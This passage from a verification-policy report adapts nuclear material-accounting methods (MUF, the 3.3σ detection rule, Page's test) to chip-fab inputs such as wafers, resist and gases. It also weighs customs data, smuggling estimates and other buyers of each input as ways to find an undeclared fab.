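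Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases almost never get a MUF of exactly zero, because every measurement is slightly off and some material stays in pipes and filters. Analysts therefore estimate the standard error of MUF, σ, which is roughly how far it differs from zero when nobody has taken anything. The glossary lists values of σ that operators should be able to achieve, based on experience in the 1970s. These are 0.2 percent at uranium enrichment plants, 0.3 percent at uranium fuel factories, 1 percent at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel, 4 percent for stored scrap and 25 percent for stored waste.

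Inspectors also have to decide how large a loss matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For chips, a natural equivalent is the number of wafers needed to make the 10,000 H100-equivalents that would matter under the MIRI draft. That is about 980 wafers for the reference fab, or about 560 if it copies the smaller dies of the Ascend 950. This section uses a round figure of 1,000 wafers.

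A verifier also needs to balance the accounts often enough to catch a diversion in time. The IAEA estimates that a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, and low-enriched uranium in 3 to 12 months. The 2001 edition of the agency's glossary sets matching goals for detecting a sudden diversion: one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A verifier should likewise assume that the undeclared fab is already running. A diverted wafer then takes about three months to become a finished die, so monthly balances would leave time to ask questions. Diverted resist gives less warning, because the fab may already have half-finished wafers to use it on.

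Nuclear inspectors cannot remeasure everything on every visit, so they use seals and cameras to show that nobody has touched what they have already checked. Some seals electronically log each opening. A broken seal does not prove theft, so inspectors settle the matter by measuring the material again. A verifier could have wafer makers seal their shipping boxes and put cameras in a fab's storeroom. *Data*, an account of Japan's plutonium by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, reports that the government pointed to seals and surveillance when asked about gaps in its balances. CNIC replied that the balances remain the core of the system.

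### The 3.3σ rule

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts how an advisory group of technical experts turned the IAEA's general aims into numbers. The group had to define a significant quantity, timely detection, an acceptable risk of missing a diversion and an acceptable rate of false alarms. According to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, its guidelines date from the 1970s and set a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent rate of false alarms.

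These percentages determine how large a loss must be before inspectors can expect to notice it. If nothing is missing, MUF follows a bell curve centred on zero, and it exceeds 1.645σ only 5 percent of the time. An alarm set at 1.645σ therefore goes off falsely in one honest balance out of twenty. If someone takes an amount L, the curve keeps its shape but its centre moves to L. For 95 percent of the shifted curve to lie above the alarm, its centre has to be a further 1.645σ higher:

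L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

A loss of exactly 1.645σ sets off the alarm only half the time. Reducing false alarms to 1 percent, a typical value in the 2022 glossary, raises the alarm threshold to 2.33σ and L to about 4σ. Diagrams in Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* show why the ratio of loss to σ matters. For the same loss, the two curves overlap less when σ is smaller, which makes them easier to tell apart.

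Under this rule, large diversions can go undetected at large plants. In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT applied it to the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, assuming one balance a year and an uncertainty of 1 percent. According to Lyman, Miller found that a diversion would have to reach 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities, to be detected. Detecting a diversion of 8 kilograms would have required a σ of about 0.03 percent.

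### Wafers can be counted

A group of declared fabs might together use one million wafers a month, about a third of Chinese demand. If σ is 0.1 percent of that, or 1,000 wafers, the rule gives a detectable loss of 3,290 wafers, almost exactly the 3,250 that the reference fab starts each month. Diverting that fab's full order of 3,900, which includes monitor wafers, would set off the alarm 99 percent of the time. A loss of 1,000 wafers would do so a quarter of the time, and the tenth-size fab's 390 would do so 10 percent of the time, little more often than if no wafers were missing.

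A σ of 0.1 percent is an assumption, and is half the lowest value in the IAEA's list. Accounts for wafers should be more accurate than that, because wafers are separate objects. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes items, such as fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as powder. Where a plant handles only items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. Wafer makers usually mark each 300 mm wafer with a code, and a fab's software records which wafers are in which box. In principle, inspectors could ask about each missing wafer by its code, however few are missing.

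A dishonest fab would probably falsify its stock list instead of admitting to a shortage. MUF would then be zero, and inspectors would have to open boxes to find the gap. The glossary has a formula for how many:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of boxes, D is the number that would have to be empty to hide the diversion, and β is the accepted chance of missing it. One million wafers in storage fill 40,000 boxes of 25, and filling the reference fab's order would empty 156 of them. Inspectors would have to open about 760 boxes for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty box. The tenth-size fab's order would empty only 16, so they would have to open about 6,800 for the same chance.

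If a fab took one wafer from each of 3,900 boxes, inspectors could probably detect it by weighing a random sample of about 30 boxes or counting their contents, because so many boxes would be short. The removal would be harder to detect if the fab filled the gaps with used wafers, and inspectors would then need to check the wafers' codes. These substitutes would be like the dummy fuel assemblies that the glossary warns about.

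Scrap is harder to check. Nuclear accountants call unverified entries such as discards "MUF tuners" if an operator can adjust them until MUF comes out as desired. If the fabs in the example actually scrapped 2 percent of their wafers (an assumed figure), or 20,000 a month, they could hide the reference fab's whole order by reporting 23,900. Inspectors could ask to see the broken pieces, but the extra 3,900 wafers should weigh about half a tonne, and a state could easily get that much scrap silicon elsewhere. The inspectors would need to find marked fragments or watch the fab collect its scrap.

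Accounting at the wafer maker is less exact because silicon is a bulk material before it is sliced. Assume that a factory making a million wafers a month turns half its silicon into wafers and the rest into saw dust and offcuts. If its σ were 0.3 percent, like that of a uranium fuel factory, the smallest loss it could reliably detect would be enough silicon for 9,900 wafers. The factory could therefore make the reference fab's wafers off the books, and its silicon account would probably still look normal. Counting finished crystals would give inspectors a better starting point than weighing raw silicon, because crystals are large, few and easy to mark.

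### Resist and gases are used up

Resist can be counted by the bottle only until the bottle is opened. SMIC's advanced lines would use about 4,200 litres of immersion resist a month, or some 1,100 one-gallon bottles, at their forecast 2026 capacity and assuming 2 millilitres per coating. The reference fab would need 228 litres a month, or about 60 bottles. Inspectors could match the lot number of each delivery to a coating machine and then to an empty bottle. That would not stop staff from pouring resist out of an open bottle or bringing back empties from the undeclared fab.

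Inspectors have to estimate how much of the resist that enters a machine ends up on wafers. Chipmakers do not seem to publish the share they waste, so it has to be calculated from the assumptions behind the earlier volumes. The machine dispenses 2 millilitres for each coating, which needs only about 0.14 millilitres, so about 93 percent goes down the drain. If inspectors measured this waste as accurately as the IAEA expects for nuclear scrap, σ would be about 160 litres. At the accuracy it expects for nuclear waste, σ would be about 980 litres, several times what the reference fab needs.

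Reading the machines' records works better. Multiplying the number of coatings by the volume of each gives the total dispensed, and if the pump is accurate to 1 percent, σ is 42 litres. If flushing pipes and discarding the last of each bottle use 10 percent of the resist, and inspectors know that amount to within a fifth, σ rises to 94 litres. The last column of the table gives the chance that one monthly balance would set off an alarm if the declared fabs were supplying the reference fab's full need.

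| Account | σ | Loss caught 95% of the time | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million wafers a month, σ of 0.1% | 1,000 wafers | 3,290 wafers | 99% |
| Three million wafers a month, σ of 0.1% | 3,000 wafers | 9,870 wafers | 37% |
| 4,200 litres of resist, pump error only | 42 litres | 138 litres | Over 99% |
| The same, with flushing and leftovers | 94 litres | 309 litres | 78% |
| The same resist, measured as scrap | 160 litres | 510 litres | 43% |
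| The same resist, measured as waste | 980 litres | 3,200 litres | 8% |

The pump figures are reliable only if the operator has set the pumps honestly, so inspectors should sometimes collect and weigh a few doses. The calculation also leaves out memory makers, which use a great deal of immersion resist. Adding their accounts to SMIC's would make σ larger, so a verifier should balance each fab separately and combine the results only when looking for a pattern across fabs.

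Gases are even harder to account for, because much of what a fab uses leaves through the exhaust. The supplier can weigh a cylinder before delivery and after its return, which shows how much gas left the cylinder but not which machine used it. The reference fab's ten lasers would add 10 percent to the neon use of a declared fab with 100 lasers. To detect that, inspectors would have to know to within about 3 percent how much neon the declared fab should use. Chipmakers halved their lasers' neon use in 2015 with new software, so inspectors would need to see each laser's settings and gas log.

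### Comparing one input with another

A fab cannot change its use of one input much without changing the others. Suppose SMIC diverted 228 litres of resist and claimed it had used the resist to recoat badly printed wafers after stripping them. A recoated wafer has to go back through a scanner, so if the claim were true, the lasers' pulse counters should show 114,000 more exposures a month than the wafer count explains. The fab could expose dummy wafers to make the numbers match, but that would take up most of one scanner's time.

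A small excess is stronger evidence when several inputs show it. The reference fab starts 5.4 percent as many wafers as SMIC's advanced lines, so supplying it would raise SMIC's purchases of each input by about that much. If inspectors could predict resist use from the number of wafers with a standard error of 3 percent, a 5.4 percent excess would be 1.8σ and would set off an alarm 56 percent of the time. If laser gas and focus rings showed the same excess, and the three errors were independent, the combined excess would be 3.1σ and the chance of an alarm 93 percent. In practice the gain would be smaller because the errors would be partly shared. For example, a new chip with two more immersion layers uses more of all three inputs.

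A careful state would divert wafers in the same proportion as resist, gas and rings, and have SMIC overstate its production by 5.4 percent. The use of each material per wafer would then look normal, but SMIC's records would show 3,250 wafers a month that entered production and never came out as chips, which it would have to report as scrap. Inspectors who count finished wafers and check scrap therefore have a better chance of detecting the diversion than those who only compare purchases.

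### Slow diversion

In the glossary, protracted diversion means that a state takes a small amount at a time. CNIC notes that for Japanese plutonium, a MUF below one significant quantity each year can total more than one over several years. Adding up successive balances can expose such a diversion, depending on where the errors come from.

The tenth-size fab would take 390 wafers a month from the account with a σ of 1,000. If the error comes from stocktaking, most of it cancels over a year, because each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. The year's σ is still about 1,000, and a loss of 4,680 wafers is almost certain to set off an alarm. If the error comes from independent mistakes in recording scrap, σ grows with the square root of time, to about 3,460 after a year, and the chance of an alarm is only 38 percent. It takes three years to reach 76 percent, by which time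 the fab could have made 120,000 accelerators. If the error comes from a pump that always dispenses slightly less than it records, σ grows as fast as the loss, and waiting does not raise the chance of an alarm.

Testing every month produces more false alarms. With a 5 percent false alarm rate per test, an honest operator has a 46 percent chance of at least one alarm in a year. Page's test is a better way to use a series of balances. The analyst subtracts a small allowance from each month's MUF, adds the remainder to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 4*, which teaches analysts to run the test on simulated data, the test detects a loss in about 50 to 60 percent of runs. That result depends on the exercise's own loss and measurement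 errors, so it doesn't show how well the test would work in a fab.

### When accounts do not balance

Nuclear safeguards show how long a gap in the accounts can last. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms, or more than eight significant quantities. Inspectors could measure the powder in place only to within about 15 percent, so they could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth and asked the operator to cut open the equipment. According to Lyman, the operator refused until a campaign group made the gap public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

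Tokai's reprocessing plant had a larger gap. In 2003 Japan reported a cumulative difference of 206 kilograms between the plutonium that should have arrived in spent fuel and the amount the plant had measured. A few months later it attributed all but 59 kilograms to waste and radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could know such precise figures, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure. Inspectors would have the same difficulty checking a fab's claim that its missing resist had gone into the drains.

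Accounts can also reveal a real loss that other systems miss. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety instruments were not working, and the material accounting staff noticed the first sign of the leak, but only about eight months after it began. That delay would be too long for chips, since the reference fab makes a significant quantity in less than ten days.

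In North Korea, inspectors found a false declaration by comparing samples of plutonium and waste. In May 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and dust from the equipment. The plutonium did not match the waste that should have come from the same operation. Chemists can also date the separation of plutonium by its slow decay into americium, and the dates pointed to several campaigns over several years. The inspectors could not tell from the samples whether North Korea had hidden grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites that seemed to store waste. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

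Resist and wafers contain no such clock. The nearest equivalent would be two records of the same event kept by different companies, such as a coating machine's wafer count and a laser's pulse count. A state can forge both, but the forgeries have to match for every day of production.

### Sites outside the accounts

North Korea's two suspected waste sites did not appear in any material accounts. Material accounting can show that a declared plant has lost material, but it cannot find an undeclared plant. This was the weakness of the early nuclear safeguards system, although Baker adds that the secret weapons programmes it missed were all discovered or abandoned before they had produced a weapon. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that, even with stronger inspection powers, the agency could not be sure of discovering every undeclared activity.

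Even if every declared Chinese fab had a MUF of zero, an undeclared fab could run on hidden stock, resist from a secret pilot line or undeclared imports. Tighter accounting of declared materials would make diversion from SMIC riskier and these other sources more attractive, so the verifier would need different evidence to find them.

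## Checking with customs and trade statistics

Customs officers record goods that cross a border, whether or not the buyer has declared a fab. The exporting country keeps its own records, so a verifier can use them without the suspect state's permission. Most governments also publish monthly totals, but these cover broad classes of goods and leave out everything a country makes and uses at home.

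### What the codes cover

Nearly all countries classify traded goods with the Harmonized System, a numbered list that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. The first four digits of a code identify a heading and the next two a subheading, and these six digits mean the same in every country that uses the system. The WCO's *Système harmonisé* defines heading 8486, for example, as machines used "solely or principally" to make wafers, chips or flat panel displays, along with their parts. Six headings cover most of the inputs a fab buys.

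| Code | Official scope | Chip inputs | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8486 | Machines for making wafers, chips and displays, and their parts | Scanners, etching and deposition tools, focus rings | Display-making, crystal-growing and packaging machines |
| 3818 | Doped elements in wafer form, doped compounds | Silicon wafers | Solar wafers, smaller wafers, silicon carbide wafers |
| 3707 | Chemical preparations for photographic uses | Photoresist, developer | Copier toner, photo-printing chemicals, resist for displays and circuit boards |
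| 2804 | Hydrogen, rare gases and other non-metals | Neon, helium, hydrogen, nitrogen | Welding argon, hospital oxygen, polysilicon |
| 2812 | Compounds of non-metals with fluorine, chlorine and similar elements | NF₃ | Phosgene, phosphorus chlorides |
| 2826 | Fluorides and complex fluorine salts | WF₆ | Aluminium fluoride for smelters, battery salts |

Inspection tools mostly fall outside heading 8486. Subheading 9031.41 covers optical instruments that inspect wafers, chips or masks, and it is narrower than any code in the table. China still buys its best inspection tools abroad, so 9031.41 may be the most useful code for a verifier to watch.

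Countries can add their own digits to the international customs codes, and some add more detail than others. The EU classification that AllThatStats lists has two lines for chipmaking machines, one for ultrasonic machine tools and one for everything else, so scanners and etchers are counted together. China's customs service counts lithography machines separately. The importing state, which may be the one under suspicion, therefore publishes the more useful figures.

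Governments could ask for more specific customs codes, such as a subheading for immersion resist, which would take little effort to add. In 2017 the WCO gave phosgene and several other chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention their own subheadings so that states could track trade in them.

### Resist imports in 2024

China records imported resist under its eight-digit code 37079090, which covers photographic chemicals not listed elsewhere. A report on the resist industry by the Shenzhen institute 深企投产业研究院 (2025) gives the 2024 totals. Dividing value by weight gives the average prices.

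| Origin | Tonnes | Million yuan | Yuan per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20,800 | 8,918 | 429 |
| All other countries | 30,600 | 7,651 | 250 |
| Total | 51,400 | 16,569 | 322 |

Most of this weight is not resist. In 2019 China still classified resist under a different code, so the institute uses that year's imports under 37079090 as a rough estimate of the weight and value of the other chemicals. Subtracting them leaves about 3,400 tonnes of Japanese resist in 2024, worth 7.1 billion yuan, or about 2,100 yuan a kilogram. By this estimate, resist makes up a sixth of the weight from Japan and four fifths of the value.

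The method assumes that imports of the other chemicals have not changed since 2019. If they had grown by 10 percent, the resist would weigh only about 1,660 tonnes and cost 4,200 yuan a kilogram. If they had shrunk by 10 percent, it would weigh about 5,140 tonnes. Its total value would barely change in either case, so an analyst can rely on the value but should treat the weight as a guess. The value must include display and circuit-board resist, because it exceeds the whole Chinese market for chip resist in 2024, which was about 6.5 billion yuan.

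The reference fab's 1.4 to 4.1 tonnes of immersion resist a year would be too small to notice in these figures. At an assumed 10,000 yuan a kilogram, the resist would add less than half a percent to the value of Chinese imports from Japan under this code. In an average month it would raise the price per kilogram of those imports by about one yuan.

A breakdown by province would help more. China's customs service publishes imports by the province where the importing company is registered. Suppose an inland province normally imports 5 tonnes of ordinary developer a month at 100 yuan a kilogram. If the reference fab's 228 kilograms of immersion resist arrived there too, the average price would jump to more than 500 yuan, and an analyst might ask who was buying. But a trading company in Shanghai could import the resist and truck it inland, and the statistics would show only a slight rise in Shanghai's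 imports.

Wafers are just as hard to pick out. Japan exported $729 million of goods to China under the wafer code in 2025, according to Trading Economics' *Japan Exports of miscellaneous chemical products to China*. A year's wafers for the reference fab would cost about $5 million, or 0.7 percent of that.

### Comparing the two sides of a trade

Analysts often compare one country's exports with its partner's imports. The figures differ even when traders report honestly. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Value of Exports and Imports April 2026* (2026), Japan values exports "free on board", which excludes the cost of the voyage, and values imports with freight and insurance included. Chinese imports from Japan should therefore be slightly higher than Japanese exports to China.

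A comparison also needs two sets of figures collected separately, and press reports can obscure whether they were. The Japanese chamber of commerce in China put trade between the two countries at 343.3 billion dollars in 2025, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's chip exports to China rise in 2025 despite geopolitics*. The total was 322.2 billion in Chinese customs data compiled by the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. The chamber says Japan's 28.7 billion dollars of chip exports were 17.4 percent of its exports to China, which implies total exports of 164.9 billion. China reported 164.8 billion of imports from Japan. The chamber seems to have used Chinese import figures for Japan's exports, so comparing the two would not be an independent check.

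The whole gap of 21 billion dollars must then come from China's exports to Japan, which Japan recorded as about 178 billion and China as 157 billion. Shipping costs probably explain a few percentage points of that 13 percent difference. Goods that China recorded as exports to Hong Kong but that later arrived in Japan as Chinese products may explain much of the rest.

Figures for chip tools also depend on which customs codes the analyst includes. TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) relays an analysis of Chinese customs data that puts tool imports at 47.1 billion dollars in 2024, of which 14.3 billion came from Japan. A Nikkei Asia analysis, also of Chinese customs data and republished by KrASIA as *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, puts imports from Japan at just over 42 billion for the six years from 2020 to 2025. The growth rate in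 TrendForce's account implies that imports from Japan were about 10.5 billion in 2019, so a six-year total on that basis would probably exceed 60 billion. Nikkei must have counted a narrower set of machines. An analyst who compared one year from TrendForce with a later year from Nikkei would therefore see a large false drop in imports.

### Changes with known causes

Imports jump most clearly when buyers stock up before export controls start. Chinese imports from the Netherlands rose 29.5 percent in October 2023 while EU trade with China was falling, and the South China Morning Post's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* linked the rise to Dutch controls due in January. Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%* reported that China imported 16 Dutch lithography machines in November for $762.7 million, more than ten times the value of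 a year earlier. Buying before a ban starts is legal, though Evertiq took the increase as a sign that China was evading sanctions.

Unit prices give a rough idea of what the machines were. They cost 48 million dollars each on average, while the Shenzhen institute gives an average of 74 million euros, or about 80 million dollars, for immersion scanners in 2024. If the others cost 15 million dollars each, which is an assumption, about eight of the 16 were immersion scanners, compared with the four that the reference fab needs. This estimate could be wrong if some of the machines were used, since an old immersion scanner can cost as little as a new one of a simpler type. The 2025 data in DIGITIMES's *China's high-end lithography imports shrink, unit prices soar* are also hard to interpret, because a higher average price could mean better machines or only fewer cheap ones.

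NL Times' *Dutch exports to China are shrinking* cites Statistics Netherlands, which found that Dutch exports to China fell by 15 percent in the first half of 2025, mainly because of lower exports of specialised machinery such as chip tools. In 2024, China had taken more than 40 percent of ASML's machines. Many observers attributed this to hoarding, but ASML said the main reason was the timing of deliveries. Both explanations fit the trade data equally well.

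Ordinary swings in trade are large enough to hide a fab. Chinese tool imports fell 36 percent from September to October 2025, to 4.6 billion dollars, according to Bank of America's monthly tracker, which implies about 7.2 billion in September. The October figure matched the average of the previous twelve months, so September was the unusual month. The 2.6 billion drop was more than twice the 1.1 billion that all the reference fab's machines would cost. Smaller changes are even weaker evidence. Caixin Global's *Japan's chip exports to China surge as bilateral trade rebounds* (2026) attributes a 2.3 percent fall in Japan's chip tool sales to China in 2025 to export controls, but competition from Chinese toolmakers could easily explain a fall that small.

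Trade figures for dichlorosilane show that a seemingly precise series can mislead. The Straits Times' *China hits Japan with anti-dumping measures on chip chemical* cites customs data that put July 2026 imports from Japan at 2.6 million dollars, about a third of the total. It also reports that South Korea overtook Japan as the largest supplier in 2025. At the 2025 price of 220 yuan a kilogram, 2.6 million dollars would buy about 80 tonnes. But the commerce ministry's ruling gives an average of 24 tonnes a month for the first half of 2025, when Japan still supplied 60 percent of the Chinese market.

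Part of the difference may come from higher prices and from importers rushing to buy before the deposits began in September 2026. More probably, the customs line includes other gases, which would explain why the ministry relied on an industry body's import figures. A verifier who converted the customs value into kilograms of dichlorosilane might conclude that Chinese chipmaking had tripled.

### Where goods drop out of the figures

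Goods can reach a country through a third one, and trade statistics may record where they were made, the last port they left, or both. Chinese imports of chip tools from the United States fell by more than a third in 2025, to 2 billion dollars, while those from Singapore reached 5.7 billion and those from Malaysia more than doubled to 3.4 billion. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, told Nikkei Asia that this pattern, which could be mistaken for evasion, was mainly due to American toolmakers having built factories in Southeast Asia. According to Patel and colleagues, as of October 2024 Lam could not legally ship a certain advanced etch chamber to China from its American factories, but could sell the same chamber to an advanced Chinese fab from Malaysia if no Americans took part.

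Customs data miss much of American toolmakers' business in China. The three largest earned nearly 19 billion dollars there in their 2025 financial years. Even if every tool shipped from Singapore and Malaysia were American, shipments from those two countries and the United States would account for only 11.1 billion. The gap includes service fees and software, which never pass through customs, and shipments from other countries. A verifier would learn more about American firms' sales by asking the firms.

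A machine can sit in a free-trade zone for years before a fab uses it. China counts goods as imports when they enter a bonded zone, where importers can store them without paying duty. If a scanner enters a zone in Shanghai in 2024 and leaves for an inland site in 2027, the trade statistics show one import, in Shanghai, in 2024. Patel and colleagues note that a buyer can also have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them into any fab later. A verifier with access to customs declarations could trace a machine out of the zone, but Chinese officials hold those declarations.

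Statistical offices may withhold a product's trade total, or merge it into a larger group, when one or two firms do most of the trade and the total would reveal their sales. EU rules let a trader in this position ask for this, and ASML is an obvious candidate. The Dutch government could give the verifier the hidden figures under an agreement. An outside analyst would have to use China's import figures instead, and China could suppress or alter those if it had a fab to hide.

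Traders often declare goods under the wrong code, through carelessness or fraud. An importer could declare resist as varnish or a general chemical mixture, and it would not be counted under the photographic code. Records of individual shipments sometimes reveal this because they name the sender and describe the goods. Data companies sell such records, mostly from bills of lading, the documents that accompany sea freight. TradeInt's *China Export Data for Photographic Chemical Preparations Under HS Code 370790* lists BE Pressure Supply among the exporters, though it does not sound like a maker of photographic chemicals. But Japan and China do not publish shipment records, and small bottles of resist can travel by air, so they would not appear in sea freight records.

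### Measuring smuggled chips from open records

Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025 shows how much outsiders can learn about illicit trade. Epoch AI worked from indictments and investigative journalism and barely used customs codes. It made one estimate from chips leaving lawful supply chains and another from the black market inside China.

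The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases that add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth 2.5 billion dollars. The other is in effect a material balance, comparing imports with inventory. Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the roughly 50,000 missing processors reached China.

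The model then reduces the alleged number of chips to allow for error and scales it up to include undiscovered cases. The result depends heavily on the scaling. In a simplified version, counting three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the rest gives about 190,000. Reducing that by a fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000, and if investigators find only a quarter of smuggled chips, the total is about 600,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000.

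The detection rate is the weakest estimate. Epoch AI based its 25 percent figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. At 10 percent, the discounted allegations would imply about 1.5 million smuggled H100-equivalents; at 80 percent, they would imply fewer than 200,000.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by their sales. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds chips that buyers import without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, to get a final range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because errors in one estimate partly cancel errors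 in the other. The narrower range is justified only if those errors are independent, but some of the same cases appear in both estimates. Estimates by the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are close to Epoch AI's but do little to confirm it, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figures and Epoch AI's resale model follows CNAS's.

An estimate for resist would have a wider error. The Chinese market for immersion resist was about 1 billion yuan in 2024, or some 100 tonnes at the assumed price of 10,000 yuan a kilogram. If an outsider could measure it as well as Epoch AI measured smuggled chips, the range would be about 44 to 240 tonnes, and the difference between those two figures would supply dozens of reference fabs.

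Neither half of Epoch AI's method for estimating chip smuggling would work well for a hidden fab's supplies. Selling smuggled AI chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can phone them, but a fab buys resist for its own use and has no reason to resell it. The diversion method scales up from known cases, and a sale of ArF resist that broke no export rule would not lead to an indictment. With no known cases, the method gives an estimate of zero at any detection rate.

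## Telling an undeclared fab from lawful demand

Sales records and customs data may leave a verifier with a few unusual orders that have no obvious buyer. Most unusual orders come from lawful buyers, so the verifier needs to know who else uses each input and how a hidden fab could pass for one of those users.

### Who else buys each input

Public figures rarely break these inputs down by buying industry, so the table gives rough judgements. MEMS are tiny mechanical sensors, such as those that detect a phone's orientation.

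| Input | Displays | Solar cells | Memory | Mature logic | Power devices and MEMS | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners and resist | None | None | Much | Some | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| KrF resist | Hardly any | None | Much | Much | Some | Little |
| g-line and i-line resist | Much, in their own grades | Hardly any | Some | Much | Much | Much |
| 300 mm wafers | None | None | Much | Much | Some | Some |
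| Focus rings for 300 mm tools | None | None | Much | Much | Some | Some |
| Neon-based laser gas | Some | Hardly any | Much | Much | Some | Little |
| NF₃ | Much | Some | Much | Some | Little | Little |
| WF₆ | Little | Low grades | Much | Some | Little | Little |

China's immersion resist demand can be roughly divided using forecasts for 2026. SMIC's advanced lines need about 2.1 million coatings a month. CXMT's 257,000 wafers a month need 3.9 million, assuming that each DRAM wafer has 60 printed layers and a quarter of them use immersion. Mature logic adds 1.2 million, assuming 150,000 wafers a month with eight immersion layers each. DRAM would then take about 54 percent of the total, advanced logic 29 percent and mature logic 17 percent. The reference fab's 114,000 coatings would add 1.6 percent. The estimate omits foreign-owned memory plants in China, and including them would make the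 fab's share smaller.

Wafers have a wider range of buyers. Of the roughly three million 300 mm wafers that China uses each month, CXMT would take about 10 percent, including test wafers, and SMIC's advanced lines would take between 2 and 3 percent. The remaining 87 percent or so goes to flash memory, mature logic, image sensors, power chips and foreign-owned fabs.

Demand from display and solar cell makers is easier to rule out, at least where the verifier can see the grade of the goods. Solar makers use square wafers that no chip tool accepts, and display makers print on glass with older light sources. But trade statistics combine display resist with chip resist, so display demand still matters there. Founder Securities says that mainland China is the centre of world panel production and that foreign firms still monopolise the resist for OLED screens.

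Advanced packaging plants are the buyers most likely to mislead a verifier, because advanced packaging grows along with AI chip production. Founder Securities explains that each DRAM layer in a stack of high-bandwidth memory needs its own lithography, so doubling the layers roughly doubles the lithography steps. A packaging plant could therefore buy far more resist without packaging more chips.

### Ranking the inputs

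The table ranks the inputs by how useful they are for finding the DUV reference fab. This ranking is a judgement based on the evidence for each input, and stockpiles could change it.

| Rank | Input | Does the fab need it? | Who else buys it? | How few make it? | How easily hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advanced inspection tools | Yes, bought once | Advanced logic and memory fabs | KLA and very few others | Hard, unless bought early |
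| 2 | Immersion scanners and their laser chambers | Yes; about three chambers a year | Logic and DRAM fabs | Two scanner makers, two main laser makers | Hard, unless bought early |
| 3 | Immersion resist | Yes, with fresh supplies every few months | Logic and DRAM fabs | About five firms, plus Chinese newcomers | Easy: 30–90 bottles a month |
| 4 | ArF mask blanks and mask writers | Yes, though a declared shop can make the masks | Every advanced mask shop | A handful | Easy |
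| 5 | Etching and deposition tools | Yes, bought once | All 300 mm fabs | About ten, several of them Chinese | Fairly hard |
| 6 | Focus rings | Yes, every few weeks | All 300 mm fabs | Many | Easy |
| 7 | 300 mm wafers | Yes, with no substitute | All 300 mm fabs | About ten | Easy to lose in a national total |
| 8 | High-purity WF₆ | Yes, in small amounts | Mostly memory makers | Four large firms | Easy |
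| 9 | Neon-based laser gas | Yes, but recycling cuts orders | Every fab with DUV scanners | A few dozen purifiers at most | Easy |
| 10 | NF₃, helium, acids, nitrogen | Yes | Many industries | Many | Very easy |

EUV scanners and resist would rank first for a fab that used EUV, but this ranking omits them because the reference fab doesn't need them. Equipment ranks above consumables mainly because toolmakers know where they installed their machines. That knowledge helps little if the state bought the machines long before the agreement.

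### Cover at three distances

A hidden fab can pose as a business in another industry when it buys goods that industry also uses. For example, a front company could order NF₃ for a display plant or sulphuric acid for a fertiliser works. This does not work for immersion resist, because no display or solar maker has a scanner that can use it. Inspectors can also ask what the supposed plant produces and check whether its purchases match. For example, they could question a display plant that buys NF₃ every month but hardly any glass.

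A declared fab that makes mature chips gives better cover, since it lawfully buys nearly everything on the list. If such a fab started 40,000 wafers a month with eight immersion layers each and also ordered the reference fab's resist, its resist purchases would rise by 36 percent, to enough for nearly 11 layers per wafer. Inspectors who knew its products could notice. The same order would raise resist purchases for SMIC's advanced lines by only 5.4 percent.

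Chipmakers can manipulate what counts as mature, though. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT's memory process fell under American controls in 2022 and escaped them in 2023, when the rules changed how its features are measured. CXMT also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. A verifier would do better to define a mature fab by something inspectors can count, such as immersion exposures per wafer.

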